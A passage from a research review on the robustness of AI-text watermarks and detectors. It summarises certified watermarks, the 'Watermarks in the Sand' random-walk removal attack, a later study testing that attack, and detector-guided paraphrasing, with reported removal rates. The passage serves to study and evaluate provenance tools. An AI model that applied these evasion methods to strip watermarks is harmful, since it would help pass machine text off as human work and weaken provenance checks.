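About 80 per cent of the certified radii for embeddings were larger than 20. Feng and colleagues estimate that a radius of 20 corresponds to an average of about 44 random replacements, but an attacker can choose replacements that are further from the original words. Most pairs of tokens were up to 4 units apart, and 25 replacements, each 4 units from the original, would reach a radius of 20, since √25 × 4 = 20.

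The certified watermark did not consistently outperform the fixed green list against paraphrasing. When ChatGPT reworded text from LLaMA-7B, the certified watermark caught 70 per cent and the green list 73 per cent, though the certified watermark did better on text from two smaller models. Users of the certified watermark also can't set its false-positive rate in advance, which is a serious drawback for a tool that people might use to accuse someone. The rate varied from 0.8 to 5.4 per cent in the main tests.

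### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023; Hanlin Zhang, not Huan Zhang) argue that strong watermarks are impossible. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as 11 edits. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks if the attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt, and can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and can eventually lead from one good response to any other.

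The attack is a random walk. The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality hasn't fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all good responses. A watermark with a low false-positive rate marks only a small share of those responses, so the final text is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme. The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original, so a student, for example, could use any essay that would get the same grade.

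The attack needs a prompt with more than one good response, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark does too, since it depends on a choice of good wordings. In their experiments on text from Llama 2, the attack lowered the average z-score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, and that of the fixed-list version from 8.2 to 1.5. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts, but the team compared quality only for attacks that had succeeded.

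Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on three watermarks. To see whether the walk's endpoint still depends on its starting point, they altered texts with up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document. They then asked a language model which of two originals each altered text came from. The model was right in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the rest, so the altered texts were still far from random draws. The walk may also be unable to get from some good texts to others, since a story halfway between *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would probably be bad.

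Automatic judges of quality were unreliable too. Harel-Canada and colleagues had people rate 795 altered texts, and the best automatic judge scored only 77 per cent on F1, a common measure of accuracy. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases. The figure was about 10 per cent when counting only texts that people found at least as good as the original.

These averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and attack, but an attacker would use the best attack available. After human review, the best attack on each of the three watermarks succeeded in an estimated 49, 23 and 18 per cent of cases. These estimates are rough because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination.

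Slow mixing also does not mean that a watermark will survive. The theorem requires a walk long enough that its result no longer depends on its starting point, but an attacker only needs to remove the watermark. Cheng and colleagues' guided paraphrases kept most of the original meaning, so one could probably have traced them to their sources, yet the green-list watermark survived in only 13 per cent of them. The theorem therefore describes these attacks poorly, but there is good experimental evidence for its conclusion that a determined attacker can often remove a watermark. Anyone with an unwatermarked model of similar quality can have that model write the text instead.

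### What carries over from adversarial robustness

The case for adaptive testing applies almost unchanged to text detectors. Detectors that withstood an ordinary paraphraser failed when a detector's score guided the rewriting. But the tests also have to include altered human texts, because otherwise a detector that flagged every text with signs of editing would look robust.

The mathematics of randomized smoothing also applies to text detectors, but the method has the same weakness as other certificates for text, because the size of a change indicates little about its effect on the meaning.

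Detectors have a further difficulty because editing a text can change the right answer. A chatbot's draft that a student reworks sentence by sentence may at some point become the student's own essay. Zhao and colleagues describe the two ends of this range. The detector should catch an exact copy of the model's output, but flagging a text that someone wrote without the model would be a false positive. Edits can lead gradually from one to the other, so a detector guaranteed never to change its answer along the way would be wrong at one end.

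Whether a disguised text still counts as machine-written depends on what the person asking wants to know. *IdeaLens* counts it as machine-written because the ideas came from the machine, which would suit a teacher who wants to know whether a student worked out the argument. Zhang and colleagues' attack can change even the ideas, but if programs make all the changes, the result is still machine-written.
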